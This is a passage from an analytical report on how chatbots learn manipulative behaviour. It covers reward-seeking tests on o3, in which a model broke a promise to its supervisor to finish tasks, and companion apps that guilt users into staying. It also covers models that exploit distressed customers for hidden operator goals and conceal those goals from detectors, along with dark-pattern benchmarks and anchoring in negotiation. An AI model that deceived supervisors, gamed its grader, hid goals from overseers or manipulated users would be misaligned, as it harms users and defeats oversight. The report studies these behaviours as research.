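| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. Some of these claims were small inventions. One sales pitch described a watch case as "silicone", which wasn't in the product description, and a post about a bombing put the death toll at 80 when the news report gave it as at least 78. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

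The paper's summary makes the trade-off look starker than these figures do, because it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from a different training method. The Llama model with the 6.3-point lead had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The 14.0% rise came from the Llama model in the table and amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. Of the increases in the table, only the one in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is clearly too large to be due to chance.

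El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one written by the Llama model before training on text feedback and one written after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. What the model learned from simulated customers also worked on real people. Misrepresentation rose by only a third of a percentage point, so it can't explain much of this lead. The model must have learned other ways to make a pitch appealing, and nobody has sorted those into useful information, livelier writing and cues that exploit a bias.

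As with the simulated therapy users, the harm depends on how the experimenters built the audience. When El and Zou gave the characters demographic profiles instead of life stories, misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly, though it had risen with the first audience. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and may punish fabrications that a simulated audience would let pass.

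### Habit or strategy

A chatbot may flatter people out of habit, because flattering replies earned high scores and so became more common. Or it may predict what its scorer is likely to reward and write that. Both would exploit a bias under the definition used here. But a habit should show up in similar conversations whether or not the chatbot is being tested, whereas a chatbot that predicts what will be rewarded might stop flattering whenever it recognized a test for flattery.

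Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to tell the two apart. They use "grader" for whatever scores a model's output, and call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, a stray note in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers, and the model returns 4.

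Telling a model in the prompt what its grader wants is an unreliable test, because the model may not believe it or may realize it is being tested. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one way of writing a piece of code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If both copies write the code the same way, the model is following a habit, but if each writes it the way its own grader supposedly prefers, the model's behaviour depends on what it believes will earn a reward.

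The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run for capabilities, without safety training. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more strongly than earlier ones. When the documents contrasted two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less.

Another experiment tested the model's honesty when it conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to complete its work. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time when they stated that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. For an early version, the figures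 were 40% and 24%. Training had made the model's honesty depend much more on which behavior the documents described as rewarded.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a strategy, but it comes from coding tasks rather than conversations with users. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims accordingly, suggesting that a model might rely on simple habits for pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason about its grader in tasks that resemble its training.

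Habit explains the behavior of the chatbots trained on user reactions more simply than planning does. Saying goodbye to someone who is typing gibberish is unlikely to earn a heart reaction, and looks more like a phrase that training has reinforced. Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. This reasoning almost always presented harmful encouragement as good for the user, and rarely included an openly harmful motive. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, but these results can be explained without assuming that a chatbot plans around its ratings.

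In *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, an online discussion of the work, one of the researchers replied that the method could be used to study sycophancy, though the team had not explored such uses much. A chatbot trained on hearts would need a slightly different test, because the user and the grader are the same person. The documents could separate what users reward at once from what they later say they wanted. One copy of the chatbot would learn that users give hearts to praise but are later grateful for criticism, and the other would learn the opposite. If only the first copy flattered people, its flattery would depend on what it expected to earn hearts, while equal flattery from both copies would point to a habit.

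## Whether dark patterns in chatbots are designed, prompted or learned

Dark patterns, a term from 2010, are designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, usually to the provider's benefit. A shopping site may show a countdown that restarts whenever it runs out, or hide the button that cancels a subscription. Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018), in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, sorted examples by the designer's strategy, such as nagging, obstruction (making an action needlessly difficult) and sneaking (hiding or delaying information). Their approach assumes that a designer had a strategy, but when a chatbot begs a user not to log off, there may be no designer who chose that behavior.

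### Dark patterns on shopping sites

In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues searched about 11,000 shopping websites with an automated crawler and found dark patterns on about 11% of them. A chatbot could easily use three of their seven categories because they need only words: social proof ("35 people bought this today"), scarcity ("only two left") and urgency ("offer ends in ten minutes"). Some sites displayed invented customer activity. The researchers also identified 22 outside companies that supplied ready-made dark patterns, so a shop owner could install one without designing it.

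The crawler looked for suspicious text and missed purely visual tricks, so 11% is a minimum. Counts depend heavily on the method. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found at least one dark pattern in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps.

Dark patterns can change choices a great deal. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered Americans a data protection plan of doubtful value. About 11% accepted when the choice was neutral, 26% with mild dark patterns and 42% with aggressive ones. Only the aggressive version angered people. In a second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Telling people that others had accepted worked moderately well, and urging them to act now did not increase acceptance. A dark pattern's presence on many websites is therefore not evidence that it works.

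### A/B testing as selection

In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and keeps the one that does better on some measure, such as sales. This can favour a dark pattern even if nobody intends to manipulate anyone. Suppose 3% of a shop's visitors buy something, and an employee adds a countdown, believing it helps people decide. If the countdown raises the rate to 3.3% and each version has 50,000 visitors, it will win by about 150 sales on average, and chance would make it lose in fewer than one test in a hundred.

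The test measures purchases but not regret, so a countdown that rushes people into buying can win just as a clearer product photograph can. A company that runs many such tests could accumulate dark patterns without planning to. This process resembles best-of-N selection with customers as the judges, and it too can select only from the versions proposed.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. *Dark Patterns: Past, Present, and Future* (Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) traces dark patterns partly to the spread of A/B testing, but this is a historical argument, not an analysis of companies' test records. The Upworthy headlines come from a rare public archive of such tests, in which negative words had a real but small advantage. To measure how much testing contributes, researchers would need to see which versions a company tried, how each performed and which it kept.

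Live comparisons of chatbots, like the user trial of the flattering GPT-4o update, work the same way. Developers who compare models by counting messages can end up choosing one that manipulates users into talking longer, even if its training never rewarded longer conversations.

### Testing chatbots for dark patterns

Kran and colleagues wrote 660 prompts, with a language model's help, to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. They sent the prompts to 14 models, the newest from 2024, and had three of those models judge all the answers. The judges found a dark pattern in 48% of cases on average.

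| Category | What counted | Average rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content on request | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Suggesting that it is a person or has feelings | 35% |
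| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Slight dishonesty that reinforces the user's views | 13% |

These rates come from prompts that the researchers designed to provoke bad answers, so they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter dark patterns. Some categories are also broader than the usual meaning of the term. A distorted summary may be a mistake that benefits nobody, and writing harmful text for a user who asks for it does not steer that user. In one retention prompt, the user asks the chatbot to talk every day, and the reply "I'd be delighted to" would count as a dark pattern, though many people would call it polite.

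Kran and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not why they wrote it, so their results can't show that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, as they conclude. A chatbot that ranks its own maker first may be following an instruction, or its training data may have contained more praise of that company. The researchers found that models from the same company had similar rates of dark patterns and suggested that company values may explain this, but such models also tend to share data and training methods.

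*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues) extended the test to nearly 40 models, including some from 2025 such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Dark patterns appeared at an average rate of about 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. The 40% drop from the earlier test doesn't show that dark patterns became less common, because the new test has different prompts and more categories, and leaves out cases where a model refused to answer on safety grounds. User retention remained high, at 72% in Chinese and 75% in English, whereas anthropomorphization was only 4% and 2%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest overall rates, about 18% in Chinese and 12% in English.

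One of the new categories concerns authority cues. Ten models that show their reasoning received prompts meant to make them present it in a way that would lead users to overestimate an answer's reliability. They did so about 27% of the time on average, with rates ranging from roughly 5% for Tencent's Hunyuan-T1 to more than 50% for GLM-Z1-32B, so training a model to reason does not inevitably produce this behaviour.

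### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

The best evidence from commercial products concerns companion apps, which offer characters for friendship, romance or support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

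The researchers then tested six popular apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a ready-made goodbye and classified the reply. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to try to keep the user from leaving. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never did this.

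To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and people could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. The table compares each tactic's share of the apps' manipulative replies with the number of further messages people sent in the experiment.

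| Tactic | Example | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Further messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 3.60 |
| Coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13.4% | 1.59 |
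| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 |

Fear of missing out kept people writing by making them curious. Other tactics made some people angry enough to argue, and many answered out of politeness. Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing, and in about three quarters of them the person had repeated that they wanted to leave. People therefore probably did not want most of the extra use, though staying another minute or two is a small harm.

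In a separate experiment, people read one of these replies and said how likely they would be to stop using the app. Possessive replies made them more likely to say they would stop than a neutral goodbye did, but replies that appealed to fear of missing out did not. A company that tracked both conversation length and cancellations would have reason to keep the fear-of-missing-out replies and remove the possessive ones. Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild dark patterns also influenced people without putting them off.

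The apps' two most common tactics were the two least effective at prolonging the conversation, and the most effective one made up less than a sixth of the manipulative replies. If developers had strongly optimized these apps for messages after a goodbye, we would expect the most effective tactics to be the most common. The pattern fits imitation of romantic fiction and clingy partners at least as well as it fits optimization. It doesn't rule out optimization, because the apps may have been optimized for something else, such as return visits, and a paid participant who is new to a character may respond to guilt differently from someone who has talked to it for months.

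Engagement training alone also doesn't easily explain the differences between apps. Chai, which said in 2023 that it selected replies to keep people talking, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. But its system may have changed since then, and the researchers tested it through a programming interface (API), which may not behave exactly like the app. Nobody outside the other companies knows how much they optimize for engagement.

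Another possible source is the characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters, and users create many of the characters on such apps. A user who writes a jealous girlfriend has in effect asked for jealous replies. If jealous characters attract more users, the app's popularity rankings will favour them even though the underlying model hasn't changed. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether optimization, developers' prompts or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) produced the replies. Flourish is evidence that a companion app can avoid such replies, but it differs from the other apps in several ways, and the study doesn't establish which of them explains the result.

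### Designed features and generated sentences

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) describes 37 patterns that could occur in chatbots. The researchers, who worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, derived the list from earlier research on websites, games and other technology. The patterns fall into five areas: collecting data, misleading users about information, prolonging use, simulating emotional bonds, and pressing people to pay.

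One of their examples is a message in which ChatGPT suggests taking a break. The option to keep chatting is a large black button, while the option to stop is plain text reading "This was helpful". Replika, a companion app, rewards people for logging in every day. Developers had to build the button and the reward, so both are designed features, even if the companies chose them after A/B tests.

When the researchers asked Meta's chatbot to promise to keep a secret, it answered "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although company staff may be able to read conversations. Probably no one at Meta wrote that line for the chatbot to use. The model may have learned it from conversations between friends or from raters who liked warm answers, or it may have been following instructions to sound friendly.

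Joshi and colleagues accept that a chatbot can produce dark patterns without anyone intending it, but they argue that differences between platforms show the influence of design choices. That is reasonable if design includes the choice of training data and rewards. Their list includes dark patterns that could occur as well as ones that already do. For instance, they report no evidence that companies target users at vulnerable moments, and no chatbot yet that makes people pay to keep what they already have.

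Follow-up questions are a harder case. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, drew partly on the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults. They found that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often praise a request, answer it and then offer to do more. For example, after explaining how to cook potatoes, a chatbot offers more ways to cook them. The researchers point out that longer conversations benefit companies that sell advertising or charge people who reach a message limit.

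A plausible business motive doesn't show where chatbots got the habit of offering extra help. Rewarding user reactions can discourage it, since the chatbots Meta trained on users' heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The habit might be encouraged by training on conversation length, by raters who find the offers helpful, or by a line in the system prompt. A good offer also saves the user effort, so researchers would have to ask users whether they wanted the extra help before calling the offers a dark pattern.

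### Deceptive designs in generated websites

Language models also sometimes add dark patterns that nobody requested when they write code for websites. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models from 2024 and 2025 produce 1,080 parts of online shops, such as shopping carts, discount banners and cancellation pages. Four interaction designers checked them and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them.

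None of the requests asked for deception. A third named no one's interests, another third included nine business goals, such as maximizing sales and time on the site, and the rest included seven principles of usable design. Compared with requests that named no one's interests, business goals raised the share of outputs with deceptive designs by 15.8 percentage points, and usability principles lowered it by 5.8. Together with the overall figure, these changes imply rates of about 52% with no stated interest, 68% with business goals and 47% with usability principles.

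Most of the problem was therefore present without any mention of profit. The most likely explanation is imitation, because models learn to write web pages from existing ones, many of which push customers towards a purchase. But the four models also had later training, in which people or other models may have rated pages more highly if they looked more commercial. Chen and colleagues did not compare the models with their versions from before that training.

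The 52% is not comparable with the 11% of shopping sites in the 2019 crawl, because the designers used a much broader definition and could see colours and layouts as well as text. They may also have counted some unfinished work as dark patterns. One shopping cart, for example, had no way to remove an item, which a shop's owner wouldn't want either. A cancellation page that dwells on everything the member will lose is more clearly a dark pattern.

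In a second experiment with 216 more components, adding human values to the instructions reduced deceptive designs more than focusing on usability or explicitly telling the model to avoid deceptive designs. A prompt can therefore weaken or strengthen a learned habit, so if behaviour changes when the prompt does, that does not prove the prompt originally caused it.

### Hidden goals from operators

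*The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, from November 2026, isolates the effect of instructions more cleanly. The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, and had 15 models give advice as a company's chat assistant. They first asked each model 20 times without a sales goal and kept the cases in which it clearly preferred one option. They then told it to get the customer to choose the other. In one case, an airline passenger could have a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal, but stopped doing so when its instructions told it to promote the voucher.

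The customers' messages also came in pairs that differed by a single sentence. In one pair, one customer wrote that money was extremely tight and the other that money was not an issue. Other pairs contrasted anxiety with calm, ignorance with knowledge, and having nobody to ask with having family and friends. If a model more often used the customer's situation as a reason to buy when the customer was vulnerable, and the sales goal widened that difference, the goal had led the model to target the vulnerability.

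Nine openly available models steered customers towards the operator's option in 13.9% of replies without the goal and 54.1% with it. Three Gemini models did so in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies with the goal. In the open models, the goal increased exploitation of money trouble by 10.4 percentage points more than it increased exploitation of its opposite. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. Twelve of the 15 models targeted money trouble, distress or both. The models mostly presented the cost as a saving or an investment when the customer was short of money, and offered relief when the customer was anxious. One told an anxious customer with a head injury to stay at home and sleep.

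The models pushed customers who had nobody to ask about as often as other customers, and they pushed uninformed customers less often than knowledgeable ones. So they were not taking advantage of every weakness a customer mentioned. Offering the models points for each success raised the open models' rate of pushing to 69.3% and increased the targeting of customers who were in distress or short of money. Williams and colleagues showed that training on feedback can teach a model to target susceptible users, but these results show that a model can also do so on instruction, without further training.

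OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies, however the researchers worded the goal. The older GPT-4.1-mini pushed it in 66.9%. Developers can therefore build models that resist such goals, but progress is uneven, since the newest of the three Gemini models strongly exploited distress and money trouble. The customers and decisions were invented, and each exchange ended after one reply, so the experiment doesn't show how many real customers would have followed the advice.

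The same researchers tested whether an outsider could tell from a conversation that an operator was behind a model's push towards an option. This matters because models sometimes steer people towards the worse option even when no operator has given them a goal. Given one push with an operator behind it and one without, a trained detector picked out the operator's about 94% of the time if the model hadn't been told to hide the goal. When the instructions did tell the model to hide it, accuracy fell to 61% for the open models and 53% for the others, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the detector on examples of hidden goals raised the 53% to 84%, but such training can't cover every way of hiding a goal.

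Replies that exploited the customer's situation could still be detected when the goal was hidden. A regulator could therefore have good evidence that a chatbot exploits people without being able to tell whether the operator, the developer or the training data was responsible. The researchers suggest that platforms require operators to register their commercial goals. This would help with honest operators, but an operator that hides its goal from customers may also leave it off the register.

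### What a developer would have to publish

Researchers usually test models through APIs, which may leave out the system prompt and other parts of the product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional thinking, compares APIs with chat interfaces and notes that researchers almost never test the interfaces people use. If a companion app pleads with users but its model doesn't do so through the API, something in the product is probably responsible. If the model pleads in both settings, training may be the cause, but API tests alone can't show which stage of it.

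To settle the question, a developer would have to publish the product's full instructions, including character descriptions and operators' goals, and show how the chatbot behaves without them. It would also have to test copies of the model saved after each stage of training on the same conversations, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy in open models. If the copy trained only to predict text already pleads with departing users as often as the finished chatbot does, imitation is enough to explain the pleading. If the pleading appears only after a stage that rewards long conversations, that stage is the most likely cause.

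Confirming the suspicion would require training a second copy without that reward, as at Meta, and keeping everything else, including the prompt, unchanged. Causes can also combine. Suppose a starting model pleads in 5% of goodbyes. Engagement training alone raises this to 10%, a prompt to be affectionate alone raises it to 12%, and the two together raise it to 37%. The prompt then adds 7 points to the starting model but 27 to the trained one. Neither cause accounts for a fixed share of the total, and a developer who tested only one at a time would miss most of the effect.

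Finally, the developer would have to disclose which versions it compared in A/B tests, how often each showed the behaviour, what it measured and which version it released. Without those records, the developer could truthfully say it never trained its chatbot to plead with users, even if it had repeatedly chosen the version that pleaded most.

Rates on standard test conversations would be enough, so companies would not need to publish private ones. They may still refuse to reveal their rewards and prompts to competitors. An independent auditor could then run the comparisons under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the results.

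## Social proof and anchoring

Of the four biases, social proof and anchoring have the weakest evidence that chatbots learn to exploit them without being trained to. The most relevant evidence on anchoring comes from a model that learned to haggle with another model, and the evidence on social proof is almost entirely indirect. A compliment can earn a thumbs up at once, but a claim about what other people choose or a high first price mostly gets results later, when somebody buys, agrees or changes their mind.

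### Rewards that would favour each cue

Many questions give a chatbot no opportunity to benefit from social proof or anchoring. A rater comparing two explanations of why the sky is blue has little reason to prefer the one that mentions how many people believe it, and the question involves no price or estimate that a first number could influence.

Social proof might still earn good ratings in some conversations. Telling users that most people share their opinion flatters them, and telling a worried user that many people feel the same way may comfort them. The incentive to use social proof is probably stronger when the score depends on the user's decision. "Most customers in your position choose the middle plan" can persuade a hesitant customer to buy, and "more people support this every year" may shift a user's opinion.

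Anchoring increases a chatbot's reward when that reward depends on a number, such as the price of a sale or the size of a donation. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot describes three desk chairs that cost $200, $400 and $900. It can mention the $900 chair first or last, with otherwise identical descriptions. When the $900 chair comes last, 30 of every 100 customers buy the $200 chair and 10 buy the $400 chair, so the shop takes $10,000. When the $900 chair comes first, $400 seems less expensive, so 22 customers buy the $200 chair and 18 buy the $400 one, and the shop takes $11,600. But some customers find it pushy to hear about the most expensive chair first, so the share who give a thumbs up falls from 50% to 45%.

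The table shows what the formula for RLHF predicts at a pressure of 5 if the starting model mentions the $900 chair first in 10% of its replies. The revenue score is the average spending per customer, in hundreds of dollars.

| Reward | Score with the $900 chair last | Score with the $900 chair first | High price first, after one round | High price first, after three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
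| Ratings | 0.50 | 0.45 | 8% | 5% |
| Revenue | 1.00 | 1.16 | 20% | 55% |

The chatbot would learn opposite habits from the same customers, depending on whether the shop rewarded revenue or ratings. If the shop averaged the two scores, training would slightly favour the high opening price, but that result depends on the units. If revenue were measured in thousands of dollars, the fall in ratings would outweigh the gain in revenue, and training would make the high opening price rarer.

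All customers receive the same information, so the order alone leads eight of them to choose the more expensive chair. This shows a bias but not harm. To test premise 5, the shop would have to ask customers a few weeks later whether the better chair was worth the extra $200.

Customer ratings may not always discourage anchoring, particularly if they are given after the deal. A customer who pays $400 after hearing about a $900 chair may feel they got a bargain. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), language models played both sides in price negotiations. Prices were higher when the seller opened with a high anchor, yet buyers were more satisfied in 32 of 50 cases, perhaps because they had talked the seller down. The researchers selected those cases from 322 simulations, and the buyers were language models, so this is only a reason to test the idea on real customers.

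### How often models use these cues

Akbulut and colleagues collected the largest set of conversations on this subject. Their experiments involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, who made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. About a third read information cards, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative cues, while in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

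Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The most common were appeals to fear, blaming or belittling outsiders, and appeals to guilt. The list also included pressure to conform, which wasn't among the top three, but it didn't include anchoring.

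Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the two versions of Gemini changed minds on policy, with or without the extra cues, though both did so more often than the cards. If that is generally true, rewarding a chatbot for changing opinions would do little to increase its use of these cues. But the average may hide differences between cues. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged outsiders. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

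Social proof was also rare in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Each of the study's 274 participants talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, which asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for itself or recommended a hotel. A language model sorted the chatbots' sentences by persuasion strategy. Before the conversation, about half of the participants had played the part of a language model in training, as a lesson in how AI works, and this lowered their odds of being persuaded by 42%.

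| Task | Appeals to social norms | Appeals to scarcity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charity donation | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Money for the chatbot | 0.9% | 6.4% |
| Hotel recommendation | 1.3% | 15.0% |

More than a third of the sentences were greetings and other talk with no persuasive purpose. Appeals to norms made up just under 2% of the remaining sentences in every task. Even the chatbot told to do anything in its power to extract money rarely mentioned what other people did. A manual check found that about 88% of the labels were right, so such low rates are approximate.

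The high rate of scarcity appeals in the hotel task came largely from the task's design. Fan and colleagues gave the promoted hotels few available rooms, and the prompt allowed the chatbot to use availability as an argument. If an operator supplied sales figures instead, the chatbot might use social proof just as easily, and it would need no further training. Shopping sites already display social proof claims.

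Models seem to use anchoring much more often when they negotiate. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared how often models and human negotiators used anchoring followed by gradual concessions, and found rates of 50% for GPT-4.1-nano, 34% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for people. OpenAI has since replaced these small models, but the results show that a negotiating chatbot could already use anchoring often before a company trains it on revenue, and that training could then amplify it. Social proof would spread more slowly because models start out using it rarely, at least outside sales talk.

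Low counts may also reflect what researchers look for. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on 15 kinds of manipulation, including false urgency and faked authority, but not social proof or anchoring. The study by Fan and colleagues had no separate category for anchoring, so a chatbot that asked for $100 before settling for $20 would not have added to the count.

### What training for persuasion has taught models

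If social proof were especially persuasive, models optimized for persuasion should learn to use it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of such optimization. Almost 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about a political issue and rated their agreement with statements about it on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation.

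One of the methods was best-of-N selection. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. With openly available models, this increased the average shift by 2.32 points. With models that companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5, it added only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models produce more consistent replies, which leaves less variation to select from.

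The selected replies contained more factual claims, about 1.15 more per conversation for the open models. Asking for facts also worked better than any other strategy the researchers put in the models' instructions. Models told to provide information shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on some well-known psychological techniques, such as reframing an issue to fit the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

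Comparing across strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with a shift of 0.30 points. At that rate, 1.15 additional claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained by selection. The reward model therefore probably favoured other features too, possibly including statements about what other people think.

The researchers used language models and professional fact-checkers to assess more than 466,000 claims, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. Accurate facts are a legitimate way to persuade someone, but a stream of specific claims that nobody has time to check can work as an authority cue. The optimization seems to have taught models something closer to using this cue than to using social proof. It also gave them little reason to target individual participants,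 since using information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average.

Two studies used reinforcement learning to train the persuader. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) rewarded a small Llama model for moving another model's opinion along a seven-point scale. Training raised the average shift in three-round conversations from 0.21 to 0.38 points, which they attribute to more information and better-calibrated claims. Across the models they tested, the most common strategies were evidence, credibility and describing an argument's impact.

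In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to get simulated people to accept proposals on topics such as health care and money. It won full acceptance in 52.5% of new scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained model. It learned to start by asking about the other person's concerns, which it did in about 80% of its first messages, and then to offer a concrete plan and ask for a commitment. The researchers counted five kinds of conversational move, which did not include social proof or anchoring.

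What these persuaders learned also depended on their listeners. The simulated people in the second study were told to resist more when the persuader pressured them or repeated itself, so pressure to conform would have been a poor strategy whatever its effect on real people. Simulated listeners can also be too easy to persuade. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI reported success rates of up to 57% when one model tried to get money from another. In their own version, which used a different persuader model and human listeners, only 11 of the 34 people who had not taken the lesson agreed to pay.

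The reward in advertising is closer to the one in the chair example. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that writes advertising text. Meta trained a reward model on how advertisements performed, measured by clicks, and then used it to train AdLlama with reinforcement learning. Lines such as "Join two million happy customers" or "Was $80, now $40" might well earn more clicks, so AdLlama could learn to write them without anyone requesting them. A higher click rate alone would not show that it had. Meta would have to count such lines in advertisements the model wrote for the same products before and after training, excluding any claims the advertiser supplied.

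### Models taught a list of tactics

Some researchers give a model psychological tactics and train it to choose among them. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) used eleven tactics, including conformity, scarcity and flattery. Three small models wrote messages with these tactics to convince a listener model of false facts, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris instead of Munich. The researchers then trained each model to prefer the messages that had succeeded.

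This experiment shows how a tactic's success affects its spread once a model has tried it, but not whether a model would discover social proof by itself, because the researchers put it on the list. The table compares each model's success rate before training, when it tried to persuade a copy of itself, with the number of its messages that appealed to conformity when it was free to choose its tactic.

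| Model | Success with no set tactic | Success with conformity | Conformity messages before training (of 1,919) | Conformity messages after training (of 1,919) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 20.8% | 21 | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.4% | 43.0% | 18 | 36 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 68.1% | 71.1% | 11 | 54 |

Conformity spread most in Falcon, the only one of the three models it had helped, and became slightly rarer in Llama, where it had backfired. These results fit the theory, but the decline in Llama could be due to chance, and three models are too few to establish a pattern. Even in Falcon, fewer than 3% of messages relied on the tactic after training with examples of it.

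### A buyer that learned to open low

The case for anchoring is better, because a model has learned it, or something very like it, from a reward that did not mention it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer to haggle over products from Amazon. The buyer and the seller started as copies of the same Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The buyer had a secret budget and the seller a secret cost, below which it could not sell. When a deal was possible, the buyer's reward was

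(budget − price) / (budget − cost)

With a budget of $100 and a seller's cost of $60, the buyer earns 0.25 points for a price of $90 and 0.75 for a price of $70. The buyer earns nothing if there is no agreement and loses one point for offering more than the budget. No human rated the conversations.

Before training, the buyer tended to open with an offer close to its budget, which left it almost nothing to gain. Within about 12 rounds of training, it learned to make much lower first offers, and the final prices fell. But between rounds 12 and 20, its offers were so low that many negotiations ended without a deal, and it had to learn to support them with better arguments. A reward for money can therefore encourage anchoring and also limit how extreme the anchor becomes.

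The low offers that Liu and colleagues call price anchoring can work without exploiting a bias. A low offer hides the buyer's budget and leaves room for concessions, and even a rational seller might lower the price if the buyer seems unwilling to pay much. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this problem by using a wheel of fortune, whose number was unrelated to their question about the United Nations. Researchers could adapt this method to a negotiation by having the buyer mention an irrelevant low number, such as the price of an unrelated product, before making the same offer.

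A haggling chatbot also exploits the seller's bias, whereas the shop's chatbot exploits the customer's. The user saves money and so has good reason to give a thumbs up. User ratings would then reward anchoring as surely as revenue does, because the seller, who loses money, doesn't rate the chatbot.

### Chatbots that are themselves anchored

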